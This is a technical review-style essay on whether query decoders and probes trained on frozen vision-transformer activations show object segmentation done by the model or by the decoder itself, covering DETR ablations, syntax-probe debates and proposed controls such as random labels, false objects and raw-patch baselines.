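Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but much less from an untrained transformer. A more restricted probe, which used the same matrix for keys and queries, extracted at most 23 bits. When they used BERT's own attention weights instead of training new ones, no head's weights closely resembled syntax trees. BERT's heads could extract most of the tree, but the experiment doesn't show that they do. Pimentel and colleagues point out that each head might use part of the information.

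#### Does one cross-attention layer qualify?

A query decoder with one cross-attention layer closely resembles an attention head in a vision transformer. The model's own head scores position $j$ for position $i$ as

$$\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt d}$$

The decoder replaces the query $W_Q x_i$ with a learned vector $q$. If the model adds a constant term when it computes queries, as is common, one of its attention heads could also produce $q$ for every image, and therefore the same attention weights as the decoder.

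A query trained outside the model still follows the rule, which restricts the probe's architecture but not the source of its weights. Pimentel and colleagues also trained their probe's weights from scratch. The query should be the same size as those in the model's heads, read the activations those heads receive, and add no position codes of its own. If the query succeeds under these conditions, it shows that an ordinary head could collect the object's attributes.

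The rest of a set decoder is harder to justify. A DETR-style decoder has 100 separately learned queries, self-attention between them, and an output network trained to produce a list without duplicates. A transformer's layers also contain small networks that could serve as a simple output head, but the model may have nothing that corresponds to all these parts working together. One cross-attention layer can therefore satisfy the rule for reading an object's attributes, but not for producing the whole list. This conclusion comes from comparing the architectures. Pimentel and colleagues tested only language models.

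The rule gives sensible results in all three thought experiments. The model's first layer reads the raw patches, and it probably can't list objects by itself. If the next layer undoes a scrambling, a matching probe can too. If one token holds a finished list, an attention layer and the small network after it could select an entry.

However, the rule doesn't determine how much of the model to copy. A probe that matches one layer is small, but one that matches the next twelve layers may be able to find objects by itself. At an image encoder's last layer, there may be no later component to copy. In LeWorldModel, the predictor takes the frame's vector as input, so a matching probe would resemble the predictor's first layers rather than DETR.

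### The dispute over syntax probes

Research on language has already faced the question of whether a probe differs from a system built for the same task. The structural probe, introduced by Hewitt and Manning in 2019, learns a matrix $B$ so that the distance between two words' vectors,

$$d_B(w_i,w_j)=\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert$$

approximates the number of steps between the words in the syntax tree. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, compared it with a parser, a program for finding syntax trees. The parser used the same distance formula and number of parameters, and differed only in its training loss. The structural probe learned to match every distance, while the parser learned to make the true tree shorter than any other.

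They trained both on multilingual BERT's activations. The parser found more of the correct links in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 percentage points in English. But when they measured how well the predicted distances matched the true ones, the structural probe did better in every language. This advantage disappeared when they converted both methods' predictions into trees before measuring the distances, leaving an average difference of 0.0006. So two methods of equal size gave opposite impressions of the same activations, depending on the loss and the score.

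Hall Maudslay and colleagues conclude that a probe differs from a parser mainly in what the researcher intends to use it for. They agree that probes should be simpler than models built for high performance, but see no reason to design them differently in other ways.

The parser also shows how a fixed algorithm can contribute to a probe's result. It only needs to learn which words are "near" and which are "far", and a standard algorithm then builds the tree. Similarly, if a probe predicted which pairs of patches belong to the same object, a simple algorithm could join them into objects. The resulting list of objects would contain more structure than the individual pair predictions.

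One reviewer objected that a parser can't show whether BERT discovered trees, because the parser always outputs a tree. Hall Maudslay and colleagues replied that the structural probe also learned from trees, which had been converted into distances. Both points apply to query decoders. Hungarian matching trains the queries to output separate objects, so separate outputs are not evidence about the probed model. But a per-position probe trained on object masks also learns from labels already divided into objects.

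*Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested what the probes had learned by using "Jabberwocky" sentences, which are grammatical but contain invented words. According to *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025), the probes' performance did not carry over to these sentences, so the probes may rely on shallow cues. A comparable test for objects could use combinations of colour and shape that never occur in the decoder's training scenes.

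### Detectors on frozen backbones

This question is hardest to settle for object detectors trained on a frozen network, or backbone. *DINOv3* distinguishes its "model probing" experiments, which use linear layers or no training at all, from "more involved" decoders such as its detector. But Banerjee (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, trained detectors for dividing cells on six frozen pathology models and said this "probed the representations".

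The names vary for smaller decoders too. The network in *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026) has one learned query and works with 576 frozen image tokens from SigLIP2. It is close to the single-query probe that Michalkiewicz and colleagues used, but the paper calls it a decoder because its purpose is to locate the object that a phrase describes. In *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers*, the query decoder is part of the frozen model, and the probe is a linear layer or a two-layer network that takes the decoder's queries as input.

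DINOv3's detector has 100 million parameters, more than twice as many as the whole of DETR, which finds objects from pixels. Its transformer encoder adds to its capacity. DINOv3 trained the detector first on Objects365, a large detection dataset, and then on the 118,000 training images in COCO. The detector scored 65.6 on COCO, and 66.1 when its predictions from several image sizes were combined. The best comparison system scored 65.4 without combining predictions this way, and its training had also adjusted the backbone.

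The result is good evidence that DINOv3's activations suit a large detector, since the detector matched the best systems without changing the backbone. But the comparison doesn't include the same detector trained on raw patches, so it can't show how much the backbone contributed. Measuring description length only over the training on COCO wouldn't show this either, because the detector had already learned to find objects by training on Objects365.

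Large trained probes can also hide differences between models. In one *DINOv3* experiment, a probe with several attention layers classified actions in Kinetics-400 videos with 87.8 per cent accuracy using DINOv3 and 87.9 using PEcore, another vision model. In a tracking experiment that followed objects by comparing patch vectors, with no training, DINOv3 scored 83.3 and PEcore 49.8. The tasks differ, so the contrast can't be attributed entirely to the size of the probe, but *DINOv3* notes that training several attention layers makes differences between models less visible.

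Training can also have the opposite effect. *WALDO* (2026) tested systems that search a cluttered scene for an object after seeing one example of it. When the search only compared patch vectors with those of the example, its top choice was right 65.2 per cent of the time with DINOv3 and 57.1 per cent with C-RADIOv4, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing. With detectors trained on the same vectors, C-RADIOv4 fell much further behind. *WALDO* concludes that the gap arose during training, so a poor detector score need not mean that the vectors contain little about the objects.

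To learn about the backbone from a frozen detector, a researcher could train an identical detector on raw patches, using the same scenes and starting weights. If the detector trained on patches scored much lower, that would be evidence that the backbone had done part of the computation needed to find objects. However, the backbone might have only recognised textures and shapes, while the detector grouped the positions that belong to the same object.

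## Who does the segmentation, the model or the decoder

To judge how much the model and the decoder each contribute to a correct list, a researcher needs to know what a decoder can do by itself and how much grouping other methods have found in the activations.

### What a decoder can supply

A decoder can contribute to a correct list in five ways:

- It can add location, because position codes give every key a row and a column even if the model's own vector encodes neither.
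- It can add expectations, because each learned query can favour the part of the image where objects often appeared in training.
- It can group positions by collecting those that resemble a position it has already read.
- It can remove duplicates by comparing the queries with each other.
- It can adopt the labels' idea of an object, such as whether a mug and its handle are one entry or two.

Location and expectations enter through the same term. In the decoder's first layer, the score that query $i$ gives position $j$ is

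$$s^{(1)}_{ij} = u_i\cdot x_j + u_i\cdot p_j$$

Here $u_i$ is the query's where-probe, $x_j$ is the activation vector and $p_j$ is the position code. The second term is the same for every image, so it acts as a map of the places that query $i$ weights more heavily.

Suppose an image contains two identical red balls, one in each half of an 8 by 8 grid, and the activations encode nothing about location. With scores of 5 on the balls and 0 on the background, each ball again gets 48 per cent of the weight. A position term that adds 3 throughout the left half raises the left ball's share to 91 per cent and cuts the right ball's to under 5 per cent. A second query that adds 3 throughout the right half instead would put most of its weight on the right ball. The decoder could then list both balls, although the activations contain nothing that distinguishes them.

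DETR's queries specialise by image region and box size, but apparently not strongly by class. Carion and colleagues built an image with 24 giraffes, and DETR found all of them, although no training image had more than 13.

Self-attention between the queries removes duplicates, as *Group DETR* (2022) also explains. *DS-Det* (2025) describes how, among similar queries, the class score of the one matched to the object gradually rises during training, while the scores of the unmatched ones fall. *MDS-DETR* (2026) makes duplicate removal explicit with a block that sorts the queries by confidence before masked self-attention.

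Removing duplicates can also require some segmentation. If two queries both report a red ball at row 6.5, column 4.5, the decoder can safely suppress one. But if two red balls touch, the queries' reports are almost as similar, so the decoder has to determine whether they describe one ball or two.

What a decoder counts as an object depends on the labels used to train it. Carion and colleagues also trained DETR, with the same recipe, to draw boxes around 53 categories of "stuff", such as sky and grass, as well as 80 categories of countable things. With those labels, the same architecture lists the sky as an object. A decoder's list shows that the activations contain enough information to divide the scene according to the labels, but the model itself may use a different division.

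### What a second layer makes possible

Each first-layer score depends on only one position, but checking whether two positions match takes a score that depends on both.

Suppose a model marks each object's positions with a tag of +1 or −1, and an object's tag varies between images. Two positions belong to the same object if the product of their tags is +1. No weighted sum of the two tags can express this rule. With a weight of $w$ on each tag, the pair (+1, +1) scores $2w$, (−1, −1) scores $-2w$, and the mixed pairs score 0, which lies between them.

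One layer can still separate these two objects without comparing positions, because one query can respond most strongly to +1 and another to −1, and Hungarian matching allows the objects in either order. This works as long as the model uses a small set of tags that keep their meaning from image to image. If the tags vary more freely, fixed queries can fail to separate objects. Suppose the tags are directions on a circle and four queries respond most strongly to 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Two objects with tags at 10 and 40 degrees would then both be closest to the first query's direction.

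In the second layer, the query contains what the first layer read. Leaving out the constants, normalisation and small networks between layers, the new score is

$$s^{(2)}_{ij} = \sum_{l} \alpha_{il}\; x_l^\top M\, x_j, \qquad M = \frac{W_V^\top W_O^\top W_Q'^\top W_K'}{\sqrt d}$$

The weights $\alpha_{il}$ and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ come from the first layer, and the primed matrices come from the second. Each term compares position $j$ with a position $l$ that the query attended to in the first layer. The expression $x_l^\top M x_j$ has the same form as the quadratic probe that Li and colleagues trained on pairs of patches. A two-layer decoder can therefore contain a same-object probe and use it to collect the rest of an object after finding one part.

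The first layer still has to favour one object, even if only slightly. Suppose two identical balls have unrelated tags, and a weak preference for the left half of the image gives the left ball 60 per cent of the first layer's attention and the right ball 40. If a full match with a tag scores 5, the balls score 3 and 2 in the second layer, and the left ball's share rises to 73 per cent. In the third layer it rises to 91 per cent. If the first layer split its attention equally, the balls would stay tied at every layer. These invented numbers ignore the background and assume that each layer's query contains only the latest average.

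The formula allows $M$ to match either tags that the model has computed or colours and locations. If it matches tags, the decoder follows the model's own grouping. But "the same colour and close by" is also enough to segment plain coloured shapes, even on raw image patches. Both kinds of grouping become possible at the same depth, so the need for a second layer doesn't by itself show which one a decoder uses.

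### Evidence from DETR's parts

Carion and colleagues removed parts of DETR and retrained it, which gives some idea of how much each part contributes. The table shows the average precision (AP) on COCO.

| Version of DETR | AP |
|---|---|
| Full model with six encoder layers | 40.6 |
| Three encoder layers | 40.1 |
| No encoder layers | 36.7 |
| Position codes in the decoder only | 39.3 |
| Position codes and query vectors added once, at the input | 39.2 |
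| No position codes, query vectors added once, at the input | 32.8 |

Removing DETR's encoder lowered AP by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 points on large objects. Carion and colleagues suggest that the encoder separates the objects. In their examples, encoder positions attended mainly to other positions on the same object, while the decoder attended mostly to extremities such as heads and legs. But the model still scored 36.7 AP without the encoder, so the decoder and the convolutional network could together detect many objects on their own.

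The 7.8-point drop to 32.8 overstates the effect of the position codes, because that version also added the query vectors only once instead of at every layer. The version that scored 39.2 also added them only once but kept the codes, so the codes themselves account for about 6.4 points. The model still scored 32.8 without the codes, and the coordinates it needed to predict boxes could only have come from the convolutional network's vectors.

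To measure the effect of depth, Carion and colleagues scored the predictions after each of the six decoder layers in a version trained for longer, whose final AP was 42.0. AP rose by 8.2 points from the first layer to the last. They then filtered the predictions with non-maximum suppression, a standard procedure that deletes a box if it overlaps heavily with a more confident one. Filtering improved the first layer's predictions, helped less at later layers and slightly lowered AP at the last ones by deleting correct boxes. This is expected from the formulas, because the queries can't exchange information about the image until the second layer.

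Some of the 8.2 points therefore come from removing duplicates, and the rest from reading the image better. The 8.2 points may overstate what a one-layer decoder would lose, because DETR's first layer also has to prepare the input for five more layers. In a decoder trained with only one layer, that layer could be used entirely for the final prediction.

These results are also limited as evidence about probes because DETR's convolutional network kept training with the rest of the model, at a tenth of the learning rate. When the encoder or the codes were missing, the network could adapt to compensate, which a frozen model can't do.

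### Query decoders on frozen activations

In *PMT*, Cavagnero, Norouzi and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on frozen vision transformers. Their systems use queries to outline every object and background region in an image. They measured panoptic quality (PQ), a score out of 100 that combines how many regions a system finds with how closely it outlines them.

One system scored 56.4 on COCO with frozen DINOv3 activations, using several components to process the activations before a standard query decoder read them. Removing these components one after another lowered the score to 54.0, 52.9 and finally 52.0, a total drop of 4.4 points. The last version is the closest to a query probe, since little remains besides the frozen model and the query decoder.

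In another test, the queries joined the patches inside the last frozen layers of DINOv3, with no separate decoder, and the score fell to 6.8. A separate six-layer decoder on the same frozen model scored 53.7, so the activations can't be the cause of the low score. Cavagnero and colleagues attribute it to the frozen attention layers, which had never processed such queries in training.

Their final design feeds this six-layer decoder activations from several depths of the model and adds position codes to the decoder's attention. The codes raised the score by 0.2 points on DINOv3 and 0.5 on DINOv2, much less than the 6.4 points in DETR. The systems differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that the DINO models' patch vectors already encode most of the location information that a decoder needs.

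Depth also had a smaller effect than in DETR. Two decoder layers reached 54.0, four reached 55.6, and both six and eight reached 56.1. The frozen model had a much larger influence:

| Training of the frozen model | Final design (PQ) | More elaborate decoder (PQ) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| DINOv2 | 55.5 | 55.7 |
| Labels from ImageNet-21K | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| Labels from ImageNet-1K | 44.6 | 47.0 |

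Changing the frozen model while keeping the decoder design lowered the score by up to 11.5 points, so the decoder couldn't make up for everything the weaker models lacked. The gap between the two decoders also widened from 0.3 to 2.4 points as the activations got worse, so the more elaborate decoder apparently compensated for some of the missing processing.

The results don't separate grouping from recognition, since PQ depends on both. A weaker model might group patches just as well but confuse the categories. The final design also lets patches exchange information inside the decoder, so the decoder could regroup them itself. The study doesn't include a decoder trained on raw patches for comparison.

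### Testing for the grouping directly

A probe on pairs of patches avoids most of these complications because it doesn't have to produce a list. Li and colleagues trained their quadratic probe on photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with outlines for individual objects. The table gives the probe's accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet labels | 84.2 |
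| CLIP | 82.9 |
| MAE | 76.3 |
| Always answering "different" | 72.6 |

MAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, scored only 3.7 points above the constant answer. All four models are vision transformers of similar size, so the architecture alone doesn't produce a signal that this probe can detect. A stricter baseline, which uses one threshold on the distance between the two patches' vectors, was 77.2 per cent accurate and reduces DINOv2's lead from 17.6 to 13 points.

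Li and colleagues also compared different kinds of probe, and the results fit the argument about depth. A linear probe, which adds a score for each patch, did much worse than the quadratic one. Another probe used ten object queries trained with Hungarian matching. It assigned each patch to the queries using linear scores, much as the first layer of a query decoder would, and then checked whether two patches had the same assignment. This probe also did worse than the quadratic one from the middle layers on, which Li and colleagues attribute to the information lost when a probe sorts continuous vectors into a few categories.

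To test whether the signal distinguishes individual objects, Li and colleagues used an image with two identical red cars, a different red car and a red boat. The probe could tell the identical cars apart in the middle layers of DINOv2, but by the last layer it often treated patches from both as the same object. The patches' coordinates also became harder to read late in the network. Separating identical objects requires location information because, as they prove, a transformer layer computes the same output for identical patches unless position codes distinguish them.

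#### Scrambling the same-object signal

Next, Li and colleagues altered the binding vector, their name for the part of each patch's vector that the probe uses, at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. In one test they shuffled the binding vectors among the patches of an image. In another they replaced each one, partly or completely, with the average over the patch's true object. They then retrained linear heads on the altered activations for semantic segmentation, which labels each patch with a category, and instance segmentation, which also separates objects of the same category. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions.

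| Change to the binding vectors | Semantic overlap (%) | Instance overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Half of them shuffled | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| All of them shuffled | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Moved halfway to the true object's average | 44.9 | 36.4 |
| Replaced by the true object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 |

Shuffling reduced performance by 6.9 points on instance segmentation and 4.9 points on semantic segmentation. The larger drop on instance segmentation is expected if the vectors help to separate objects. Shuffling also raised DINOv2's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. The instance segmentation head used the ten-query design, so the result applies fairly directly to fixed queries.

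However, shuffling creates combinations of features that the model never produces, which could do damage unrelated to grouping. Shuffling an equally large random part of each vector would have shown how much of this damage to expect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume binding features can be cleanly separated from other features, and that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

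The replacement test is harder to interpret. Adding correct information about every object improved instance segmentation by only 1.9 points. Either the activations already contained most of what the head could use, or a linear head with ten queries couldn't use much more.

Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, found that some attention heads in several vision transformers follow continuous curves from patch to patch. Disabling these heads often weakened the same-object signal specifically in images where a continuous curve was a useful clue. This is evidence that the frozen models do part of the segmentation themselves, at least for synthetic images made to isolate that clue.

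A signal for whether two patches belong to the same object does not by itself give a list of objects. A query decoder needs information about which patches belong together and which features do, such as that the same object is both a circle and blue. Huang and colleagues distinguish between these two kinds of information.

### How far the signal reaches

An accuracy of 90 per cent can hide systematic failures, because two patches from the same object are usually close together. Singal therefore measured how the probe's predicted probability of "same object" changes with the distance $d$ between two patches that do share an object. The results fit

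$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

The first term fades with distance at a rate set by $\lambda$, while $c$ stays constant. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and $c$ about 0.43, so at 10 patches the first term has fallen to 16 per cent of its full size. CLIP gave similar values, while MAE had almost no signal to measure.

On ADE20K, the probe's probability that two patches from the same object belonged together fell with distance. For objects larger than 64 patches, it fell from 0.74 for close pairs to 0.50 for the most distant. A probe with no information would also output 0.50, since it trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. At any given distance, the probability was nearly the same for smaller objects, so large objects cause more errors mainly because they contain more distant pairs. In a separate measurement, accuracy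 on same-object pairs fell from 97.5 per cent for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6 per cent for those over 64.

The floor seems to reflect category. The probe did 12 to 13 points worse on objects of the same class, and this gap hardly changed when Singal compared pairs at equal distances or objects of equal size. With a simple similarity score between patch vectors, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points overall but 27.8 for objects under 24 patches.

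The probe grouped a part, such as a handle, with the whole object as readily as it grouped two patches of that object. A decoder trained to list handles separately would have to learn that division from its labels. Partly hidden objects were no harder for the probe than fully visible ones of the same size.

Singal is the study's only author and has no institutional affiliation. The analysis covers four layers each of DINOv2 and DINOv3, and one layer and one probe for each of the other models. The estimate of $\lambda$ varied with the probe and with how the distances were grouped, so the fading is better established than its exact range. The study doesn't identify a cause for the fading. Possible explanations include position codes, the short range of some attention heads and the shapes of objects in the training images.

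### Individuals of the same category

A probe trained on the vectors may also miss grouping information that the model's attention heads can read. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in the heads of eight frozen vision transformers, without training a probe. They compared pairs of patches on the same object with pairs on two objects of one category, such as two zebras. They matched the pairs for distance and direction because distance alone distinguished the two kinds of pair with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

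After matching, the similarity of the patches' vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63, while comparisons based on queries, keys or attention weights in the best head scored 0.62 to 0.81. Patches of one object tended to attend to the same region of the image, and patches of its neighbour attended elsewhere. When Sabri and colleagues pasted two identical zebras into a photograph, each zebra's patches attended to their own region, even in layer 10 of 12 in DINOv2 and DINOv3. Li and colleagues, by contrast, observed identical cars merging in late layers, but they used a larger version of DINOv2 and a different measure.

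Five numbers can summarise the part of a patch's query that directs it to a region. Sabri and colleagues clustered the patches by these numbers and scored how well the clusters matched the true objects, where 1 is perfect agreement and random grouping scores about 0. For DINOv2, these clusters scored 0.615, while clustering by the model's final vectors scored 0.289 and clustering by the patches' coordinates alone scored 0.325. The background remained fragmented, so the clusters aren't yet complete object outlines.

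This matters for the depth argument because the five numbers are a linear function of the patch's normalised vector. If a decoder reads the activations that enter the right head, a fixed query could give more weight to patches that attend to the upper left and so collect all of one zebra's patches in a single layer. The decoder wouldn't need to compare patches, because the model would already have marked each one with its object's approximate location. This is an inference from the formulas, and no published experiment appears to have tested it with a query decoder.

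A trained decoder may not find such a signal. SPOT, an object-centric model with seven slots trained on DINO's activations, scored 0.356 in the same test, compared with 0.398 for clustering the five numbers from DINO itself.

MAE's best attention head scored 0.81, the highest of all eight models, although Li and colleagues and Singal had both found little same-object information in MAE. A quadratic probe could in principle learn the comparison this head makes, so the earlier low scores may reflect how the probes were trained, which pairs were used or which layers were probed. The model sizes also differed. The conflict is unresolved, so a model may have grouped its patches even if a pair probe fails to detect it.

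### What this predicts for a query decoder

None of these studies tested a query decoder on objects chosen by size, distance and category, but together with the attention formulas, they suggest where such a decoder should succeed or fail.

Small, separate objects of different categories should be easy to segment, because the same-object signal is strong at short range and category alone may be enough to tell the objects apart. A two-layer decoder should do well on them if it follows the model's signal, but it could also do well with its own position codes and a simple rule about colour, so success would be little evidence of whether the model or the decoder does the segmentation.

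Large objects should need more decoder layers. In the second layer, a patch's score is the average of its matches with the patches the query has already attended to. If the first layer finds one end of a bus 20 patches long, the other end matches poorly. Each further layer can extend the region a little, because the patches at its edge match their neighbours. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) models grouping in a similar way, with attention spreading across an image between similar patches, and illustrates this over 20 steps. A decoder with too few layers might split the bus in two or draw its box too short. If extra layers fix this, the decoder has probably joined local pieces that the model had left only loosely connected.

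A decoder can partly avoid this problem if there is only one bus, because the floor in Singal's formula links distant patches of the same category and the decoder can also learn how long buses usually are. With two buses side by side, the floor also links patches of one bus to patches of the other, which makes the buses harder to separate. Large neighbours of the same category should therefore be the hardest case, with errors such as one box around both buses or one bus's colour assigned to the other.

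A decoder that handles this case well may have separated the buses itself, using its position codes and layers, or it may have found a signal like the one in the attention heads, which the similarity of the patches' vectors largely misses. Removing the position codes and varying the decoder's depth can help distinguish these two main explanations. Strong results from a single layer without position codes would be evidence that the model separated the buses, because such a decoder can't compare patches and has no location information of its own.

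## Controls on what the decoder can do by itself

Removing the position codes and varying the depth both test how much of a list the decoder computed by itself. A researcher can also change the labels, the input or the scenes, then retrain or retest the decoder. Each control can rule out only some explanations of a high score.

### Random labels and selectivity

The best-known control comes from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether probes read parts of speech from ELMo's vectors or learned to assign them during training. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept it in every sentence, so "dog" might always be an adverb. ELMo can't have encoded these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task,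 and they define selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The table gives their results in per cent for three probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

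The probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the one with 1,000 units can memorise nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, a common way to limit overfitting by switching off random units during training, raised that probe's accuracy on the random labels to 93.4 per cent instead of lowering it.

The random labels have to be assigned to words, not to single examples. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes probes trained on images with shuffled labels, which scored 0.02 to 0.20 per cent on new images, where guessing scores 0.1 per cent. Even a huge probe would fail this test, because nothing links a new image to its label. The test can expose leaks between training and test data, but it can't measure a probe's capacity.

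#### Random labels for objects

The control task carries over to objects easily. Suppose the scenes contain six colours and four shapes, which makes 24 combinations. In the real task, the decoder lists each object's position and colour. The control task replaces the colour with a number from 1 to 6, which the researcher assigns at random to each combination. Every red cube might be a 4 and every red ball a 1. If the decoder learns the numbers as easily as the colours, it has enough capacity to memorise the 24 random assignments, and its success with colours is weak evidence that the model encodes colour in an accessible form.

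The table has only 24 combinations, so a large decoder will probably memorise it whatever its input. Adding sizes and textures would make the control harder. Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks more generally, because the best model for such a task only memorises. A control task gives "love" the same label in every sentence, although in real language it can be a noun or a verb.

A high control score can also come from the probed model. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 94.28 per cent on real parts of speech and 74.48 per cent on random ones. By selectivity it was the worst probe compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the model's representations can't contribute to the control score when the labels are random.

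The same problem could arise with objects. Suppose red cubes and blue balls have label 1, while red balls and blue cubes have label 2. If the model encodes colour and shape separately, no sum of a colour score and a shape score can produce these labels. If the model has already combined them into a distinct code for each pair, such as "red cube", a linear output can. A model that binds colour to shape could therefore raise the control score and lower the selectivity, even though binding is part of what the researcher hopes to find. This argument is algebraic, and no published experiment appears to have tested it with objects.

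#### The work that selectivity can't detect

Both tasks require the decoder to find the objects before it can label them. Let $s$ be the share of objects it finds, $r$ the share of those to which it gives the right colour, and $c$ the share to which it gives the right random label. If it finds objects equally well in both tasks, then

$$\text{selectivity} = s\,r - s\,c = s\,(r-c)$$

With $s = 0.95$, $r = 0.98$ and $c = 0.60$, the selectivity is 0.36, whether the model grouped the patches and the decoder read the result or the decoder did all the grouping. Selectivity can detect memorised labels, but it can't show whether the model or the decoder did the segmentation, because the segmentation is common to both tasks.

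Researchers have adapted control tasks to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels scored higher than this second control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test for segmentation likewise needs a control that changes which positions belong together.

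### False objects

No published study appears to have tested the following proposed control. The researcher trains one decoder to list real objects and a second, identical decoder to list false objects, each of which combines halves of two real objects. In the three-object scene, a false object could combine the left half of the red cube and the right half of the blue ball. Nothing should lead the model to group these halves, so a decoder that lists false objects well must be grouping the halves itself.

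A fair comparison needs false objects that are about as compact and as numerous as the real ones. One way to get them is to place several balls in a ring, each touching the next, and colour the two halves of each ball independently. A false ball consists of the adjacent halves of two neighbouring balls. If, going clockwise, one real ball is red then blue and the next is green then yellow, the false ball between them is blue then green. The ring contains as many false balls as real ones, and each list entry has two colours and a midpoint in both tasks.

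Real balls may still be easier to learn, even from pixels, because their outlines are visible. The researcher should therefore repeat both tasks on raw patches and compare the gaps:

$$D = (R_{\text{act}} - F_{\text{act}}) - (R_{\text{raw}} - F_{\text{raw}})$$

Here $R$ is the score for real objects and $F$ the score for false ones, on either activations or raw patches. If $D$ is near zero, the decoder's advantage on real objects over false ones is no larger with activations than with raw patches. A clearly positive $D$ means that the advantage is larger with activations, as expected if the model has done some of the segmentation.

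If the decoder is large enough to score nearly 100 per cent on all four tasks, $D$ will be near zero for any model. Using a smaller decoder or fewer training scenes fixes this. $D$ can also be positive merely because the network blends nearby patches. The halves of one ball share a longer edge than the halves of two neighbours, so blending would mix the real pairs more. Repeating the test on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of $D$ blending alone can explain.

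### The same decoder on other inputs

#### Raw patches

The simplest baseline is an identical decoder trained on the image patches, with a linear map that converts each patch to a vector of the decoder's input size. If this decoder scores as well as the one on activations, the activations aren't needed for that score. For a video model, the baseline needs the patches of every frame the model processed.

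A large gap between the two decoders' scores shows that the model's processing was useful, but not whether it included grouping. Equal scores aren't conclusive either, because the scenes may be so easy that both decoders reach the maximum score.

The baseline also needs to be trained as carefully as the probe. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, studied models that generate human movement by gradually removing noise. Compared with the usual baselines, the models' layers seemed to contain information about balance and flight that was missing from the models' current estimate of the movement. Once Ghorbani tuned every probe the same way, adding a layer to the estimate improved the score by at most 0.01, although one model's layers still added about 0.08 in R² early in the noise removal.

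Ghorbani also ran a positive control, which confirmed that the method could detect a difference as small as 0.01. A query decoder needs one too. For example, a researcher could attach the same random tag to all the raw patches of one object, so that the input certainly contains the grouping, and check that the comparison detects that grouping.

#### An untrained copy

A copy of the model with random weights has the same architecture but has learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang ran a similar test by putting a random network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe was 96.3 per cent accurate on the random network, 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second. Selectivity separated them much better, at 20.6 for the random network, 26.0 for the first layer and 31.4 for the second.

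An untrained copy can also be too easy to beat, because its random layers may blur the image and make the decoder's task harder than it would be on raw patches. In Zhang's Breakout experiment, both baselines scored worse than guessing the average, but their results may not always be similar, so it is fairer to compare against whichever scores higher.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) refines the random baseline by keeping one simple property of the trained weights and randomising the rest. This can show whether that property explains the result. The study also trains an encoder together with the decoder as a further reference. For object lists, this would show how well the architecture can do when both the encoder and the decoder are trained on the labels.

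#### Every layer

Training the same decoder separately on each layer shows where the list becomes easier to recover. If a small decoder fails on early layers and succeeds on later ones, the layers in between probably do some of the computation that produces the list. If a large decoder does equally well everywhere, including on raw patches, it may be computing the list on its own each time.

A probe can be most accurate on a layer that doesn't represent the property best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first-layer probes relied more on recognising individual words, which are easier to identify there. A query decoder could similarly score highest on an early layer that preserves the image well. If its accuracy falls in later layers, those layers may no longer represent the objects, or may represent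 them in a form that the decoder can't read.

### Smaller decoders, fewer labels and no position codes

Testing a single decoder size doesn't show how performance changes with size. A researcher can train decoders with one, two, four and six layers, vary their width, and repeat each on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labelled scenes. Running the same tests on raw patches shows how much smaller a decoder can be, and how many fewer labelled scenes it needs, to reach the same performance when it reads activations instead.

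Hewitt and Liang found that the most useful restriction depends on the task. Probes for parts of speech could keep high accuracy and become more selective when trained on 400 or 4,000 sentences instead of 39,832. Probes for grammatical links between words lost much of their accuracy on the real task with less data, so a penalty on large weights worked better for them. Description length combines results from different amounts of labeled data into one number, and Voita and Titov argue that it removes the need to search for a selective probe.

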